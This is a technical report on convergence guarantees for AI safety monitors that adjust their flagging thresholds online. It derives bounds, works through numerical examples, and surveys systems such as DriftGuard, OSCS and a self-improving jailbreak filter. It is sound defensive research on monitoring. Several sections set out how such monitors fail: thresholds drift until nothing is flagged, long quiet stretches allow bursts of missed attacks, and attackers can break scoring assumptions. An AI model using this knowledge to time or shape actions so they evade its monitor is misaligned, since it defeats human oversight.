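# Convergence guarantees for safety monitors that retune themselves during deployment

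## What a self-retuning monitor is and how its update rule works

A safety monitor scores each action or output of an AI system, such as a command that a coding agent is about to run or a chatbot's reply to a user, and flags the suspicious ones. Scores range from 0 to 1, where higher means more suspicious. The monitor flags everything that scores at or above a threshold, written tau, and lets the rest through. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) mentions responding to a flag by stopping the model mid-answer, passing the case to a stronger checker, or calling in a human reviewer.

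A monitor can make two kinds of error, misses (harmful actions it doesn't flag) and false alarms (harmless actions it flags). Lowering the threshold tau makes the monitor stricter, so it produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Unless the scores perfectly separate harmful actions from harmless ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

The simplest practice is to choose the threshold tau once, before launch, using labeled examples. That choice can become unsuitable when the users, the model or the attackers change. A self-retuning monitor keeps adjusting tau during deployment using outcome feedback, which is whatever the operator later learns about whether a past decision was right. Nobody has to know the correct threshold in advance, but the traffic being monitored now influences the threshold. A convergence guarantee is a theorem about the long-run result of these adjustments,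 for instance that the error rate approaches a chosen value as the number of decisions grows. How much reassurance it offers depends on what the update rule counts as an error.

### The update rule

Let time run in rounds, with one action per round. The miss indicator e_t equals 1 if the action in round t was harmful and passed unflagged, and 0 otherwise. The rule is:

`tau_{t+1} = tau_t - eta_t (e_t - alpha)`

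Here alpha is the target rate, the error rate that the operator wants the rule to hold, and eta_t is the step size, which sets how far one outcome moves the threshold. (It carries a subscript because some versions shrink it over time.) After a miss the bracket equals 1 - alpha, so tau falls by eta times that amount. After any other round the bracket equals -alpha, and tau rises by eta times alpha. With alpha = 0.01 and eta = 0.01, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0099 and a round without a miss raises it by 0.0001. Five invented rounds, starting from a threshold of 0.6, go like this:

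| Round | Threshold | Action and its score | Decision | e_t | Change | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | harmless, 0.120 | pass | 0 | +0.0001 | 0.6001 |
| 2 | 0.6001 | harmful, 0.830 | flag | 0 | +0.0001 | 0.6002 |
| 3 | 0.6002 | harmful, 0.550 | pass (a miss) | 1 | -0.0099 | 0.5903 |
| 4 | 0.5903 | harmless, 0.595 | flag (a false alarm) | 0 | +0.0001 | 0.5904 |
| 5 | 0.5904 | harmless, 0.300 | pass | 0 | +0.0001 | 0.5905 |

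The false alarm in round 4 occurred because the preceding miss had tightened the threshold. The action scored 0.595 and would have passed at the old threshold. The rule has no separate term for false alarms, so this one moved tau by 0.0001, just as a correct decision does. Every round without a miss loosens the threshold by that amount. Undoing the effect of one miss takes 99 such rounds, so the threshold can stay level over a long stretch only if about one round in a hundred is a miss, which is the target rate.

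The rule comes from forecasting. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, used it to adjust prediction sets, sets of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. Their error indicator is 1 when the truth falls outside the set, and their adjustable number goes down after an error, just as tau does. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, write the same rule with a quantity q that goes up after an error. Substituting q = 1 - tau turns one version into the other. Gibbs and Candès explain that a larger step size follows changes in the data faster but makes the threshold jumpier. They chose 0.005 for their experiments. At a step size of 0.1, one miss in the table above would have cut the threshold by 0.099.

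In forecasting, every round has a true answer, and an empty prediction set always excludes it, so an extreme setting produces errors that push the setting back. A monitor doesn't always get this correction. If its threshold climbs above 1, it flags nothing, yet it records no miss until a harmful action arrives. This weakens one side of the long-run average bound that Gibbs and Candès proved for their rule. It also makes the exact definition of e_t important.

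### What the misses are divided by

The indicator e_t is 0 both when the monitor catches a harmful action and when there is nothing to catch, so its average over all rounds is the number of misses per action. Operators usually want to know the share of harmful actions that get through. Misses per action equal that share multiplied by the share of all actions that are harmful, so the two measures can differ greatly.

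Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and alpha is 0.01. A monitor that misses every harmful action then has a miss rate of 0.1% per action, a tenth of its target, so the rule raises tau. Starting from 0.6 with a step size of 0.01, tau passes 1 after between 4,000 and 4,500 rounds, which include only about four harmful actions. From then on the monitor is effectively off, even though its miss rate per action is still below the target.

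One repair the operator could make is to set alpha lower. To let through at most 5% of harmful actions when one action in a thousand is harmful, alpha has to be 0.00005. But the right value depends on how common harmful actions are. If they become half as common, the same alpha lets through up to 10% of them. The other repair is to apply the update only in rounds where the action was harmful, so that alpha is the share of harmful actions missed. The threshold then moves about once in a thousand rounds, and the operator first has to find out which actions were harmful.

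Published systems differ in whether they measure misses as a share of harmful inputs or of all inputs, and they sometimes use similar names for the two measures. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which moderates toxic comments, reports both. In one of its tests, the original classifier missed 15.5% of toxic comments, or 7.7% of all comments, because about half of the test set was toxic. In a stream where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same classifier would miss about 0.15% of all comments. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) chooses a threshold for detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) that unfold over several turns of conversation. It guarantees that a user-chosen percentage of attacks is blocked, so the denominator is the number of attacks.

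A third candidate is the malicious share of the inputs that a filter accepts. *SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a filter against inputs that carry a hidden trigger, formally defines the false acceptance rate this way. Its introduction describes the rate as the proportion of malicious inputs mistaken for clean ones, which is a different number, but its theorem covers the formal definition. When harm is rare and the filter accepts nearly everything, the malicious share of accepted inputs is close to misses per action, and a low value may then mean only that few attacks arrived.

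### Tuning on false alarms instead

The same machinery can run on the other error. Let f_t equal 1 when the monitor flags a harmless action and 0 otherwise, and reverse the sign:

`tau_{t+1} = tau_t + eta_t (f_t - alpha)`

With the same alpha and eta, a false alarm now raises the threshold by 0.0099, and every other round lowers it by 0.0001. Over a run of rounds without errors, this monitor therefore gets stricter, while the one tuned on misses gets laxer.

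It is also much easier to run. An action that passed cannot be a false alarm, so f_t is 0 in those rounds without anyone checking. An action that the monitor flagged usually goes to a reviewer, who finds out whether it was harmless, and that gives f_t for the remaining rounds. The miss indicator is harder to obtain because misses occur only among actions that passed, and nobody checks those by default (a later section covers these missing outcomes). Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, account for this difference in a detector for inputs unlike its training data. A person labels every flagged input but labels a passed input only with some probability p, and each bad input found among those that passed counts 1/p times to stand in for the ones nobody checked. (Their "false positive" is a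 bad input that the detector let through, which this report calls a miss.) Medicine has similar feedback. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) gives the example of diabetes prediction, where an expert may later confirm a patient's true condition and so improve future decisions.

The choice of denominator also matters less here. In most deployments nearly all actions are harmless, so the number of false alarms per action is almost the same as the number per harmless action.

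An operator who sets a false-alarm target gives up control over how many failures the monitor misses. An experiment by Schirmer and colleagues, which used fixed thresholds, shows how much this can matter. They monitored a small language model, Mistral-7B, as it worked through mathematics problems, and compared two sources of scores at the same false-alarm rate of about 30%, so both would meet the same false-alarm target. The monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when the scores came from a separate model trained to check reasoning steps, but around half when they came from Mistral's own confidence in its words.

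### Four systems from 2025 and 2026

None of the following four systems moves its threshold by the rule above. They show that "adaptive" is used for many different methods, and that these methods seldom come with a proof.

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor is the natural baseline because it doesn't adapt after launch. A verifier, a second model that judges the first, rates the safety of the output as it is generated, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the rating falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold once, on labelled examples. To control misses with 99 unsafe examples and a limit of 5%, they take the lowest threshold that misses at most four, since (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is 5%. Earlier theorems then guarantee that the chance of missing an unsafe output is at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of examples. A more cautious version guarantees this limit for all but a small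 chosen fraction of such sets. Either version can instead limit the chance of a false alarm on a safe output. These guarantees require the deployment data to be exchangeable with the examples, so that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference.

*OSCS*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, filters malicious prompts as they arrive. It updates its estimate of how scores are distributed in the incoming stream, uses that estimate to calculate how likely each input is to be benign, and accepts or rejects the input on that basis. The scores come from running existing detectors on the unlabelled stream, so the method needs neither known attacks for calibration nor feedback on which past decisions were wrong. *OSCS* proves that the false acceptance rate stays within the target plus an excess that vanishes, under conditions its abstract calls mild. Such conditions are worth checking in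 any method of this family. For example, the theorem in *SAFER*, which handles a whole batch of inputs at once, assumes that no malicious input ever scores among the most innocent-looking, and an attacker has a strong incentive to violate that assumption.

DriftGuard adapts the classifier as well as the threshold. It computes seven measures of change on each new batch of comments, ranging from shifts in wording to a rise in attacks on identity groups, and starts an update when any one of them crosses its limit. The update retrains a small set of added weights on 800 selected comments and recalibrates the threshold, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments. Xin and colleagues prove nothing about the system and test it only offline. On a dataset of deliberately difficult hate speech, the share of toxic comments caught rose from 71% to 85%. Their comparison with retraining on randomly chosen comments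 is harder to interpret, because the two miss rates they report for that baseline on the first dataset imply that one-third of the test set was toxic, while the other rows imply one-half. The measure that tracks misses also used true labels, which they acknowledge a live service may not have immediately.

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes the Self-Improving Safety Framework, which adapts by adding to a list of blocking policies. One language model, GPT-4o, judges each response before the user sees it. When the judge finds a breach, a second model writes a policy to block similar prompts in future, using either a text pattern or a measure of similarity to the offending prompt. Over five trials of 520 attacks each, 0.27% of attacks succeeded, and the list grew to about 240 policies per trial. Slater acknowledges that this low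 rate is mostly due to the judge, which does not adapt, and that the rate would stay low with the policies switched off. A better test of the learning is that policies learned from half of the attacks blocked 68.5% of the other half without the judge's help. Slater offers no theorem. The framework also has no counterpart to the small upward step of 0.0001, so the filter only gets stricter as policies accumulate, unless a person deactivates some of them.

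### Three terms from probability

The p-quantile of a collection of scores is the smallest value such that at least a share p of the scores lie at or below it. Among 200 harmful actions with different scores, the 0.05-quantile is the tenth-lowest score, and a threshold placed there lets nine of the 200 pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the update rule is a form of gradient descent, a method that takes small steps in the direction that reduces a loss, and that this loss is lowest at a quantile. For the miss-tuned monitor, we can picture the relevant collection as the harmful actions' own scores plus a dummy score above 1 for every harmless action. The rule steers tau toward the alpha-quantile of that collection. If harmful actions make up less than alpha of the traffic, the alpha-quantile is one of the dummy scores, which explains the runaway threshold in the example above.

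Observations are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when they all come from the same distribution and none affects any other, as with repeated rolls of one die. A monitor's traffic would be i.i.d. if the AI system and its users never changed and nobody reacted to being flagged. A new version of the model changes the distribution, and an attacker who rewords a blocked request and tries again makes later observations depend on earlier ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove some of their results for i.i.d. data and others for arbitrary sequences, and the i.i.d. guarantees are considerably stronger.

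An event happens *almost surely* if its probability is 1. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will almost surely see heads at some point. An endless run of tails is conceivable but has probability zero. Likewise, under a theorem that a threshold approaches some value almost surely, the probability that it fails to do so is zero. The theorem alone doesn't establish how many rounds the threshold will take to get close.

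## Different things that "the monitor converges" can mean

A claim that a self-retuning monitor converges may be about its threshold, its error rate or its accumulated loss. One deployment can satisfy some of these claims while badly failing others. For example, the threshold can settle at the best possible value while the monitor misses every harmful action, and a monitor that ignores the scores can hit its target error rate exactly.

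### Five claims

Stating the claims exactly takes two more pieces of notation. Write p_t for the probability, given everything that happened before round t, that round t brings a miss. The other is a loss, a cost that each round attaches to each possible threshold. Let S_t be the action's score if the action is harmful, and a dummy value too high for the threshold to reach if it is harmless. Then:

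- `loss_t(tau) = (1 - alpha)(tau - S_t)` if tau is above S_t (a miss)
- `loss_t(tau) = alpha (S_t - tau)` otherwise

Suppose alpha = 0.01 and a harmful action scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.60, the monitor misses the action and the loss is 0.0495. With a threshold of 0.50, the score is just as far from the threshold, but the monitor catches the action and the loss is only 0.0005. Statisticians call this the quantile loss or pinball loss. The regret R_T is the total loss of the thresholds the monitor used over T rounds, minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold.

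| Claim | Exact form, as the number of rounds T grows |
|---|---|
| The threshold settles | tau_T approaches a fixed value |
| The long-run average error rate reaches its target | (e_1 + ... + e_T)/T approaches alpha |
| The per-round error probability reaches its target | p_T approaches alpha |
| Regret grows slower than time | R_T/T approaches 0 |
| Gradient equilibrium | (g_1 + ... + g_T)/T approaches 0, where g_t is the slope of loss_t at tau_t |

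The last of these comes from *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025), which defines it for losses in general. Its meaning depends on the loss. With squared error, for instance, it means that a forecaster's average prediction matches the average outcome. The quantile loss has slope 1 - alpha after a miss and -alpha after any other round, so its slope is e_t - alpha. For this monitor, gradient equilibrium is therefore the same as the average claim.

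### The average bound and its proof

Gibbs and Candès call their version of the rule adaptive conformal inference, after conformal inference, an older technique that builds prediction sets by ranking past scores. Their main theorem is about the long-run average and assumes nothing about the data. The short proof below is for a monitor with a constant step size and a starting threshold between 0 and 1.

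The threshold tau always stays above -eta. No score is negative, so when tau is at or below 0 the monitor flags everything, no miss can occur, and the next update raises tau. Only a miss lowers tau, and each miss lowers it by less than eta, so a drop that starts above 0 must end above -eta.

Now add up the updates from round 1 to round T. Each has the form tau_{t+1} - tau_t = -eta (e_t - alpha), and on the left-hand side all the intermediate thresholds cancel. Dividing by -eta leaves:

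`(misses in T rounds) - alpha T = (tau_1 - tau_{T+1}) / eta`

Since tau_1 is at most 1 and tau_{T+1} is above -eta, the right-hand side is at most (1 + eta)/eta. The number of misses beyond the target therefore never exceeds this bound, however long the monitor runs, so the average excess shrinks like 1/T.

The threshold is in effect a running tally of excess misses, and this tally cannot grow without bound in the strict direction. The only assumption about the scores is that they lie between 0 and 1, so the argument holds whether the scoring model is good or bad, and even if an opponent chooses the traffic.

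The second half of the forecasting proof limits how far the error rate can fall below the target. It requires the threshold to stay below about 1, but when harmful actions make up less than alpha of the traffic, a monitor's threshold climbs without limit, so only the upper bound on the error rate still holds.

In the earlier case of one harmful action in a thousand, with alpha = eta = 0.01, the threshold stands at about 90 after a million rounds. If a wave of attacks then begins, about 9,000 get through in a row before the threshold falls back to 1 and the monitor can flag anything.

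The obvious fix is to clip the threshold at 1, its most lax value, whenever an update would raise it further. Clipping can only lower the new threshold relative to the update rule, so each equality in the sum becomes an inequality, eta (e_t - alpha) ≤ tau_t - tau_{t+1}. This preserves the upper bound, which is more important for safety, but loses the lower bound, because during a long quiet period the threshold stays at 1 while the average of e_t falls below alpha.

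Clipping at the strict end destroys the upper bound on the miss rate. Suppose the operator resets tau to 0 whenever it would go negative. At 0 the monitor flags everything, and the threshold rises to 0.0001. A harmful action that scores 0 now gets through, and the operator resets the threshold to 0 instead of letting it fall to -0.0098. The cycle can repeat every two rounds, for a miss rate of 50% against a target of 1%. This requires harmful actions that score 0, but the theorem was supposed to cover those too. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* treats the general case and shows that, with clipping, the average slope approaches an average of leftover terms from the rounds spent at a limit, instead of zero. For the monitor, leftover terms at the lax limit mean fewer misses than the target, and those at the strict limit mean more.

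Updating only on harmful actions restores both halves of the theorem, because a threshold above 1 then produces a miss at every update. But the monitor updates less often, so convergence takes longer. With eta = 0.01, the bound guarantees that the share missed is within one percentage point of alpha after 10,100 harmful actions, which is about ten million actions in total if one in a thousand is harmful.

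### What an average of 1% leaves room for

With alpha = eta = 0.01, the constant (1 + eta)/eta is 101. The target over 10,000 rounds is 100 misses, so the bound allows 201 misses, or about 2% of rounds. Over a million rounds it allows 10,101, which is 1.01%.

The bound reaches the full allowance only when the monitor starts at its laxest setting. By the equation above, the excess is at most (tau_1 + eta)/eta. If the monitor starts at tau = 0, this bound is 1, so its running total of misses never exceeds 1% of the rounds by more than one miss.

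Suppose this monitor goes 10,000 rounds without a miss, either because no harmful action arrives or because it catches every one. Its threshold rises by 0.0001 each round, from 0, the strictest setting, to 1, the laxest. Then 101 harmful actions arrive in a row, and the monitor misses them all. At 1,000 actions a day, that is ten days without a miss followed by a morning in which the monitor catches nothing. The average miss rate over all 10,101 rounds is still 1.00%, which matches the target.

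For all 101 attacks to pass, their scores have to stay under the falling threshold, and the last must score below 0.01. Many attacks can still pass with higher scores. If every attack scores 0.30, 71 pass in a row. If every attack scores 0.83, which most people would call suspicious, 18 still pass. The rule allows this because it lets clean days offset later misses.

A larger step size shortens the burst of misses. At eta = 0.1, the constant drops to 11. The longest run of misses from a threshold of 1 is also 11, but the threshold now needs only 1,000 quiet rounds to reach 1. The bound keeps improving as eta grows, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

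### A useless monitor with a perfect average

Suppose the step size is an absurdly large eta = 100, alpha is still 0.01, tau starts at 0, and the monitor updates only on harmful actions. Each caught action raises the threshold by 1, and each miss lowers it by 99. The monitor catches the first harmful action, which raises tau to 1. It then flags only actions with the maximum score of 1 until it misses a harmful action, which lowers tau to -98. It flags everything for the next 99 harmful actions, until tau is back at 1, and misses the next harmful action.

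This monitor misses exactly one harmful action in every hundred, and the scores don't affect which one. If one action in a thousand is harmful, it flags all traffic for about 99,000 actions and then none for about 1,000. Nobody would deploy it, but the theorem of Gibbs and Candès still applies to it, with a constant of 1.01 instead of 101, so it is the better monitor by the average claim.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the forecasting counterpart of the useless monitor and uses regret to rule it out. This forecaster predicts the full set of answers in a share 1 - alpha of the rounds and the smallest set in the rest. After T rounds, its average error is within 1/T of the target on any data. To see how regret exposes the problem in the monitor, suppose every harmful action scores 0.5. A fixed threshold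 of 0.5 catches them all at zero loss. The useless monitor, if we count its strict settings as a threshold of 0, loses 0.005 on each of 99 actions and 0.495 on the hundredth, an average of 0.0099. After 10,000 harmful actions, its regret relative to the fixed threshold is 99, and this regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of harmful actions.

Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, study a stricter requirement, that the monitor meet the target error rate separately within each group of rounds that used the same threshold. An operator could also check this on a log. The useless monitor fails the test because it has a miss rate of 0% at its strict settings and 100% at its lax one. Ramalingam et al. prove that, if the scores are spread smoothly enough, this requirement is equivalent to low swap regret, meaning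 low regret within every such group and not just over the whole run.

### Why low regret and gradient equilibrium come apart

Although the useless monitor has high regret, low regret does not guarantee the right average. Suppose an attacker sends the same harmful prompt every round, and it always scores 0.5. Let the threshold in round t be 0.5 + 0.5/t, which starts at 1 and converges to 0.5, the best possible value. After 10,000 rounds, this monitor's regret is under 5, compared with 99 for the useless monitor. But its threshold is above 0.5 in every round, so all 10,000 prompts get through.

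The example adapts one in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, where the loss is the distance from zero and the guesses approach zero from one side. It works because the slope of the loss depends only on which side of the score the threshold was on, while the loss also depends on how far away it was. Many tiny errors on the same side therefore produce almost no loss but a full-sized average slope. Large errors on alternating sides, as with the useless monitor, cancel in the average slope but add to the loss.

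Even with a smoother loss, zero regret does not imply zero bias. For squared error, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani give a counterexample that works for any sequence of outcomes that vary. Each guess is too high by exactly one standard deviation of the outcomes. The average squared error then equals the variance, which is also what the best fixed guess achieves, so regret is zero despite this bias. In the other direction, they ran gradient descent with a constant step of 0.2 on 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution. The average bias went to zero, but the regret per round levelled off above zero.

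Anyone who wants both properties therefore has to prove both or add assumptions. Ramalingam and colleagues show that low regret does yield the right average for i.i.d. data if the monitor sets its threshold without looking at the current action, as the update rule does. This result does not cover the repeated prompt, because all its scores are identical and a tiny change in the threshold can switch the miss rate between 0% and 100%. If the threshold depends on the current action, low regret can fail to yield the right average even for i.i.d. data, since the choice of threshold may be correlated with the outcome. For arbitrary sequences, low regret does not in general guarantee the right average. Ramalingam and colleagues also point out that the average bound of Gibbs and Candès does not follow from a regret bound.

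*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives a stronger kind of regret that does suffice on arbitrary sequences. It replaces each round's loss with a straight line of slope g_t and compares the monitor with every fixed threshold, including those far outside the range of the scores. If this linearized regret grows slowly enough, even against thresholds that move further out as time passes, the average error rate reaches its target. The monitor facing the repeated prompt fails this condition. Its slope is 0.99 in every round, so its linearized loss exceeds that of a fixed threshold of 0 by at least 0.495 per round.

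However, gradient descent achieves both low ordinary regret and gradient equilibrium if its steps shrink at a suitable rate. For steps proportional to 1/√t and thresholds confined to a range of length 1, a standard theorem that Angelopoulos and colleagues quote limits the regret per round to about 1.5/√T after T rounds. That limit takes roughly 22,500 rounds to drop below 0.0099, the useless monitor's average on the stream of identical scores. Until then, the theorem alone does not rule out a monitor that bad.

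### The chance of a miss in the next round

Someone deciding whether to let an agent run overnight cares about p_t, the chance of a miss now. If p_t approaches alpha, so does the long-run average. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove a quantitative version of this in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. They show that the gap between the average error probability and the target is never larger than the average of the per-round gaps. (They call the sum of the per-round gaps "regret", which differs from the regret defined above.) The converse is false, because the average can be on target while the per-round gaps stay large. Their counterexample is again a method that alternates between all and nothing. With alpha = 0.01, the useless monitor's gap is 1 percentage point for 99 harmful actions and 99 points for the hundredth. These gaps average nearly 2 points, even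 though the monitor's average error probability equals alpha.

This measure can be applied to the ordinary update rule by assuming i.i.d. data and updates on harmful actions only, so that p_t is the chance that the next harmful action gets through. With a constant step, the threshold never stops moving, and p_t moves with it. Gibbs and Candès bound how far p_t typically is from alpha once the monitor has been running for a long time. If moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the miss probability by at most one percentage point, the mean squared gap between p_t and alpha is at most eta/2. At eta = 0.01, this bound allows a typical gap of about 7 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for a target of 1%.

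Their bound is loose here because it treats every update as a full-sized step. Using the actual mix of one large step to 99 small ones multiplies the limit by alpha (1 - alpha) and reduces the typical gap to about 0.7 percentage points. So p_t might typically range from 0.3% to 1.7%, and running the monitor longer does not narrow that range.

In their work on decaying step sizes, Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that with constant steps, even on i.i.d. data with a fixed scoring model, the threshold almost surely returns infinitely often both to settings where the error probability is 0 and to settings where it is 1. This is not a practical worry at small step sizes. If harmful scores range up to 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to a level that misses everything takes at least 5,000 harmful actions in a row without a miss. At a steady miss probability of 1%, the chance of such a run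 is below 1 in 10^21.

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that the average bound itself causes part of the wobble. Even if an ideal monitor missed each harmful action with probability exactly 1%, its total number of misses would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(alpha (1 - alpha) T), or about 10 misses after 10,000 harmful actions and about 100 after a million. The update rule never lets the total get more than 101 misses away from its target, but after a million harmful actions the ideal monitor has roughly a 30% chance of being further away than that. The rule can stay within this limit only by compensating for past luck, with a miss probability above 1% after a good stretch and below 1% after a bad one.

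Gui and colleagues quantify the tradeoff between worst-case guarantees and performance on i.i.d. data. Suppose a method must keep its average within a constant times T^(-beta) of the target on every possible sequence. For beta up to 1/2, this requirement doesn't worsen performance on i.i.d. data, where the best method's total disagreement with the ideal one still grows only like √T. Beyond 1/2, total disagreement must grow at least like T^beta. The constant-step rule has beta = 1, so its total disagreement grows in proportion to time and its average disagreement never fades. They also construct a method that achieves the best possible rate by setting the threshold at a quantile of all past scores and overriding that choice only when the running total is about to break its limit.

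According to a footnote in the paper, when the limits on too many and too few errors have different exponents, the smaller exponent determines the penalty. This is some good news for safety monitors, because an operator who insists on a tight limit for excess misses, and doesn't mind having too few, should be able to avoid the penalty.

A threshold set from past scores alone, without the override, has its own per-round guarantee on i.i.d. data with no ties. Gui and colleagues quote an expected gap of at most 1/(2√(t+1)) + 1/t. This bound is about 6 percentage points at the 100th harmful action and half a point at the 10,000th, which is still half of a 1% target.

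Convergence of the threshold guarantees convergence of p_t only if the data distribution stays fixed and the scores have no ties at the limiting threshold. If the scores drift, a monitor has to keep moving its threshold to hold p_t at alpha, so a threshold that stays fixed is a warning sign.

### What an operator could say on a given day

If an operator knows that the monitor's threshold converges to a fixed value, they can expect it to hardly change once the early phase is over. But they can't tell from a limit without a convergence rate whether that phase is over. They also won't know how many harmful actions get through at a given threshold until someone measures it.

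Low regret means that no fixed threshold would have had a much lower total loss since launch. How much this guarantees depends on how well the best fixed threshold performs. If harmful actions make up less than 1% of traffic, the fixed threshold with the lowest loss can be one that flags nothing, and then low regret means only that the monitor did not do much worse than one that is switched off.

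Of the five claims, only the per-round claim directly gives the current risk, for example that the next action has about a 1% chance of being harmful and getting through. This figure is an average over the kinds of action that might come next, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular action that has already been observed is harmful.

The average claim, or equivalently gradient equilibrium, describes the monitor's record since launch, for example that misses have not exceeded 1% of actions by more than 101. The proof also works from any later starting point, with the threshold at that point in place of tau_1, so it gives the operator a limit for the coming day. If the threshold this morning is 0.2, misses can exceed the target by at most (0.2 + 0.01)/0.01 = 21, so at most 31 of today's 1,000 actions will be misses, whatever actions arrive. If the threshold is 1, the limit is 111. The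 threshold rises while there are no misses, so the limit is weakest after a long period without them.

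## When the threshold itself settles: the conditions of stochastic approximation

The long-run average bound holds for any traffic, even if the threshold never settles. Proving that the threshold does settle requires assumptions about the traffic. Two statisticians gave a workable set of assumptions in 1951, when they solved the same problem for laboratory experiments.

### The Robbins-Monro theorem

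Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who sets a level x, such as a dose, and observes a noisy response y. The average response rises with x, but nobody knows its formula. The experimenter wants the level at which it equals a chosen number alpha. Their procedure moves the level down a little after a response above alpha, and up a little after one below it:

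`x_{n+1} = x_n - a_n (y_n - alpha)`

Their main application has yes-or-no responses. Each test subject has a hidden tolerance, the response y is 1 if the tolerance lies below the level and 0 otherwise, and the procedure finds the alpha-quantile of the tolerances. The monitor's update rule is the same procedure applied only to harmful actions, with the action's score as the tolerance, the threshold as the level and a miss as the response. Gibbs and Candès brought the rule to forecasting seventy years later, with a constant step. From here on, a round is one harmful action, except where every action counts.

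Let m(tau) be the probability of a miss when the threshold is tau. The theorem then needs the following:

- m never falls as tau rises, equals alpha at some threshold r, and has a positive slope there.
- Each outcome is bounded, and its average, given the past, is m at the current threshold.
- The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

Under these conditions the expected squared distance between the threshold and r goes to zero. The statistician Julius Blum strengthened this to almost sure convergence in 1954.

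The proof shows what the step sizes are for. Write D_t for the expected squared distance in round t, and E for an expected value. Squaring the update rule gives:

`D_{t+1} = D_t - 2 eta_t E[(tau_t - r)(m(tau_t) - alpha)] + eta_t^2 E[(e_t - alpha)^2]`

The middle term is the pull toward r. It never increases the distance, because m is above alpha only when the threshold is above r. The last term is noise, and it is at most eta_t^2. Since these squares have a finite sum, the total noise from any step onward is finite, and it shrinks as that step gets later. If the distance stalled at some positive value, the pull would keep subtracting amounts proportional to eta_t from the squared distance. Those amounts have an infinite sum, so the squared distance would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

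### What the conditions demand of a deployed monitor

The curve m has to stay fixed. A new version of the monitored model, a retrained scoring model or an influx of new users can shift it. The observed miss rate is a poor detector of such shifts, because the retuning holds that rate near alpha even when the curve moves. A better check is to compare, from month to month, the share of harmful actions that score below a fixed value, such as 0.5. If about 50 of 500 harmful actions fall below it in a typical month, chance alone makes two months differ by around 10, so a jump to 80 would be a sign of drift.

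Angelopoulos and colleagues relax this condition a little. The scoring model may keep learning during deployment as long as the distribution of its scores converges, and the threshold then converges to the right value for the final model. A team that retrains on fresh attacks every week indefinitely doesn't meet this requirement and needs the theory of moving targets in the next section.

The average update must also have exactly one root r and point toward it from both sides. On fixed traffic, m never falls as tau rises, because any action that passes a lower threshold also passes a higher one. But there can still be more than one root. If exactly 1% of harmful actions score below 0.4 and none score between 0.4 and 0.6, every threshold in that gap is a root. The miss probability is 1% at all of them, but the number of false alarms may vary a lot.

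Ties cause a different problem. Suppose a language model grades suspicion in tenths, 0.4% of harmful actions score below 0.3, and another 3% score exactly 0.3. The threshold then converges to 0.3 but keeps crossing it, so the miss probability never settles. It is 0.4% when the threshold is at or below 0.3 and 3.4% when the threshold is slightly above. It averages 1% because the threshold is above 0.3 about a fifth of the time.

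To check for these cases, an operator can plot the share of labelled harmful actions that score below each candidate threshold. This takes a lot of labelled data. With a target of 1%, only about ten of 1,000 labelled harmful actions score below the root, so the plot is roughest near the root, where its shape matters.

The noise has to average out, which means that the next outcome must average m at the current threshold, whatever happened before. Attacks that arrive in campaigns violate this condition because one miss then makes another more likely. Consecutive misses in the log can reveal the problem. At a steady miss probability of 1%, 10,000 harmful actions should contain about 100 misses and only about one case of two misses in a row. Twenty such cases would rule out independent misses. Biased feedback also does damage, but it doesn't show up as consecutive misses. If reviewers overlook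 one miss in five, the threshold settles where the recorded rate is 1% and the true rate is 1.25%. More data won't correct this error, and only a second review of a sample would reveal it.

The thresholds must also stay bounded. They do so automatically when only harmful actions trigger updates, but when every action triggers them, the operator may have to clip the threshold. On i.i.d. data, clipping doesn't prevent convergence, even at the strict end, where it invalidated the average bound for arbitrary traffic. Moving a threshold back into an interval that contains r can only bring it closer to r, so the proof above still works. If a threshold keeps returning to one of its limits, r may lie outside the interval.

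The operator chooses the step sizes, so that condition is the easiest to meet on paper. Steps proportional to t^(-a) satisfy both requirements if a is above 1/2 and at most 1. The 1/√t steps that give low regret just miss, because their squares are 1/t and add up to infinity. Meeting the requirements doesn't make a schedule usable, however. Suppose alpha is 0.01 and the threshold starts 0.3 too low. It can rise by only 0.01 times the step size per round, which gives these minimum times to reach the root:

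| Step size | Sum of steps | Sum of squares | Rounds needed to rise by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant 0.01 | infinite | infinite | 3,000 |
| t^(-0.6) | infinite | 5.6 | about 580 |
| 1/t | infinite | 1.6 | about 6 trillion |
| 1/t^2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | never |

With steps of 1/t, the theorem holds, but the threshold converges too slowly for the monitor to be useful. A larger multiple of 1/t would help, but the right multiple depends on the slope of m at the root, which the operator doesn't know. With steps of 1/t^2, the threshold can rise by at most 0.016, so it stops short of r. It would still look converged on a dashboard. Shrinking steps flatten any path, so a flat line is weak evidence that the threshold has reached r. The operator has to measure the miss rate at the current threshold separately.

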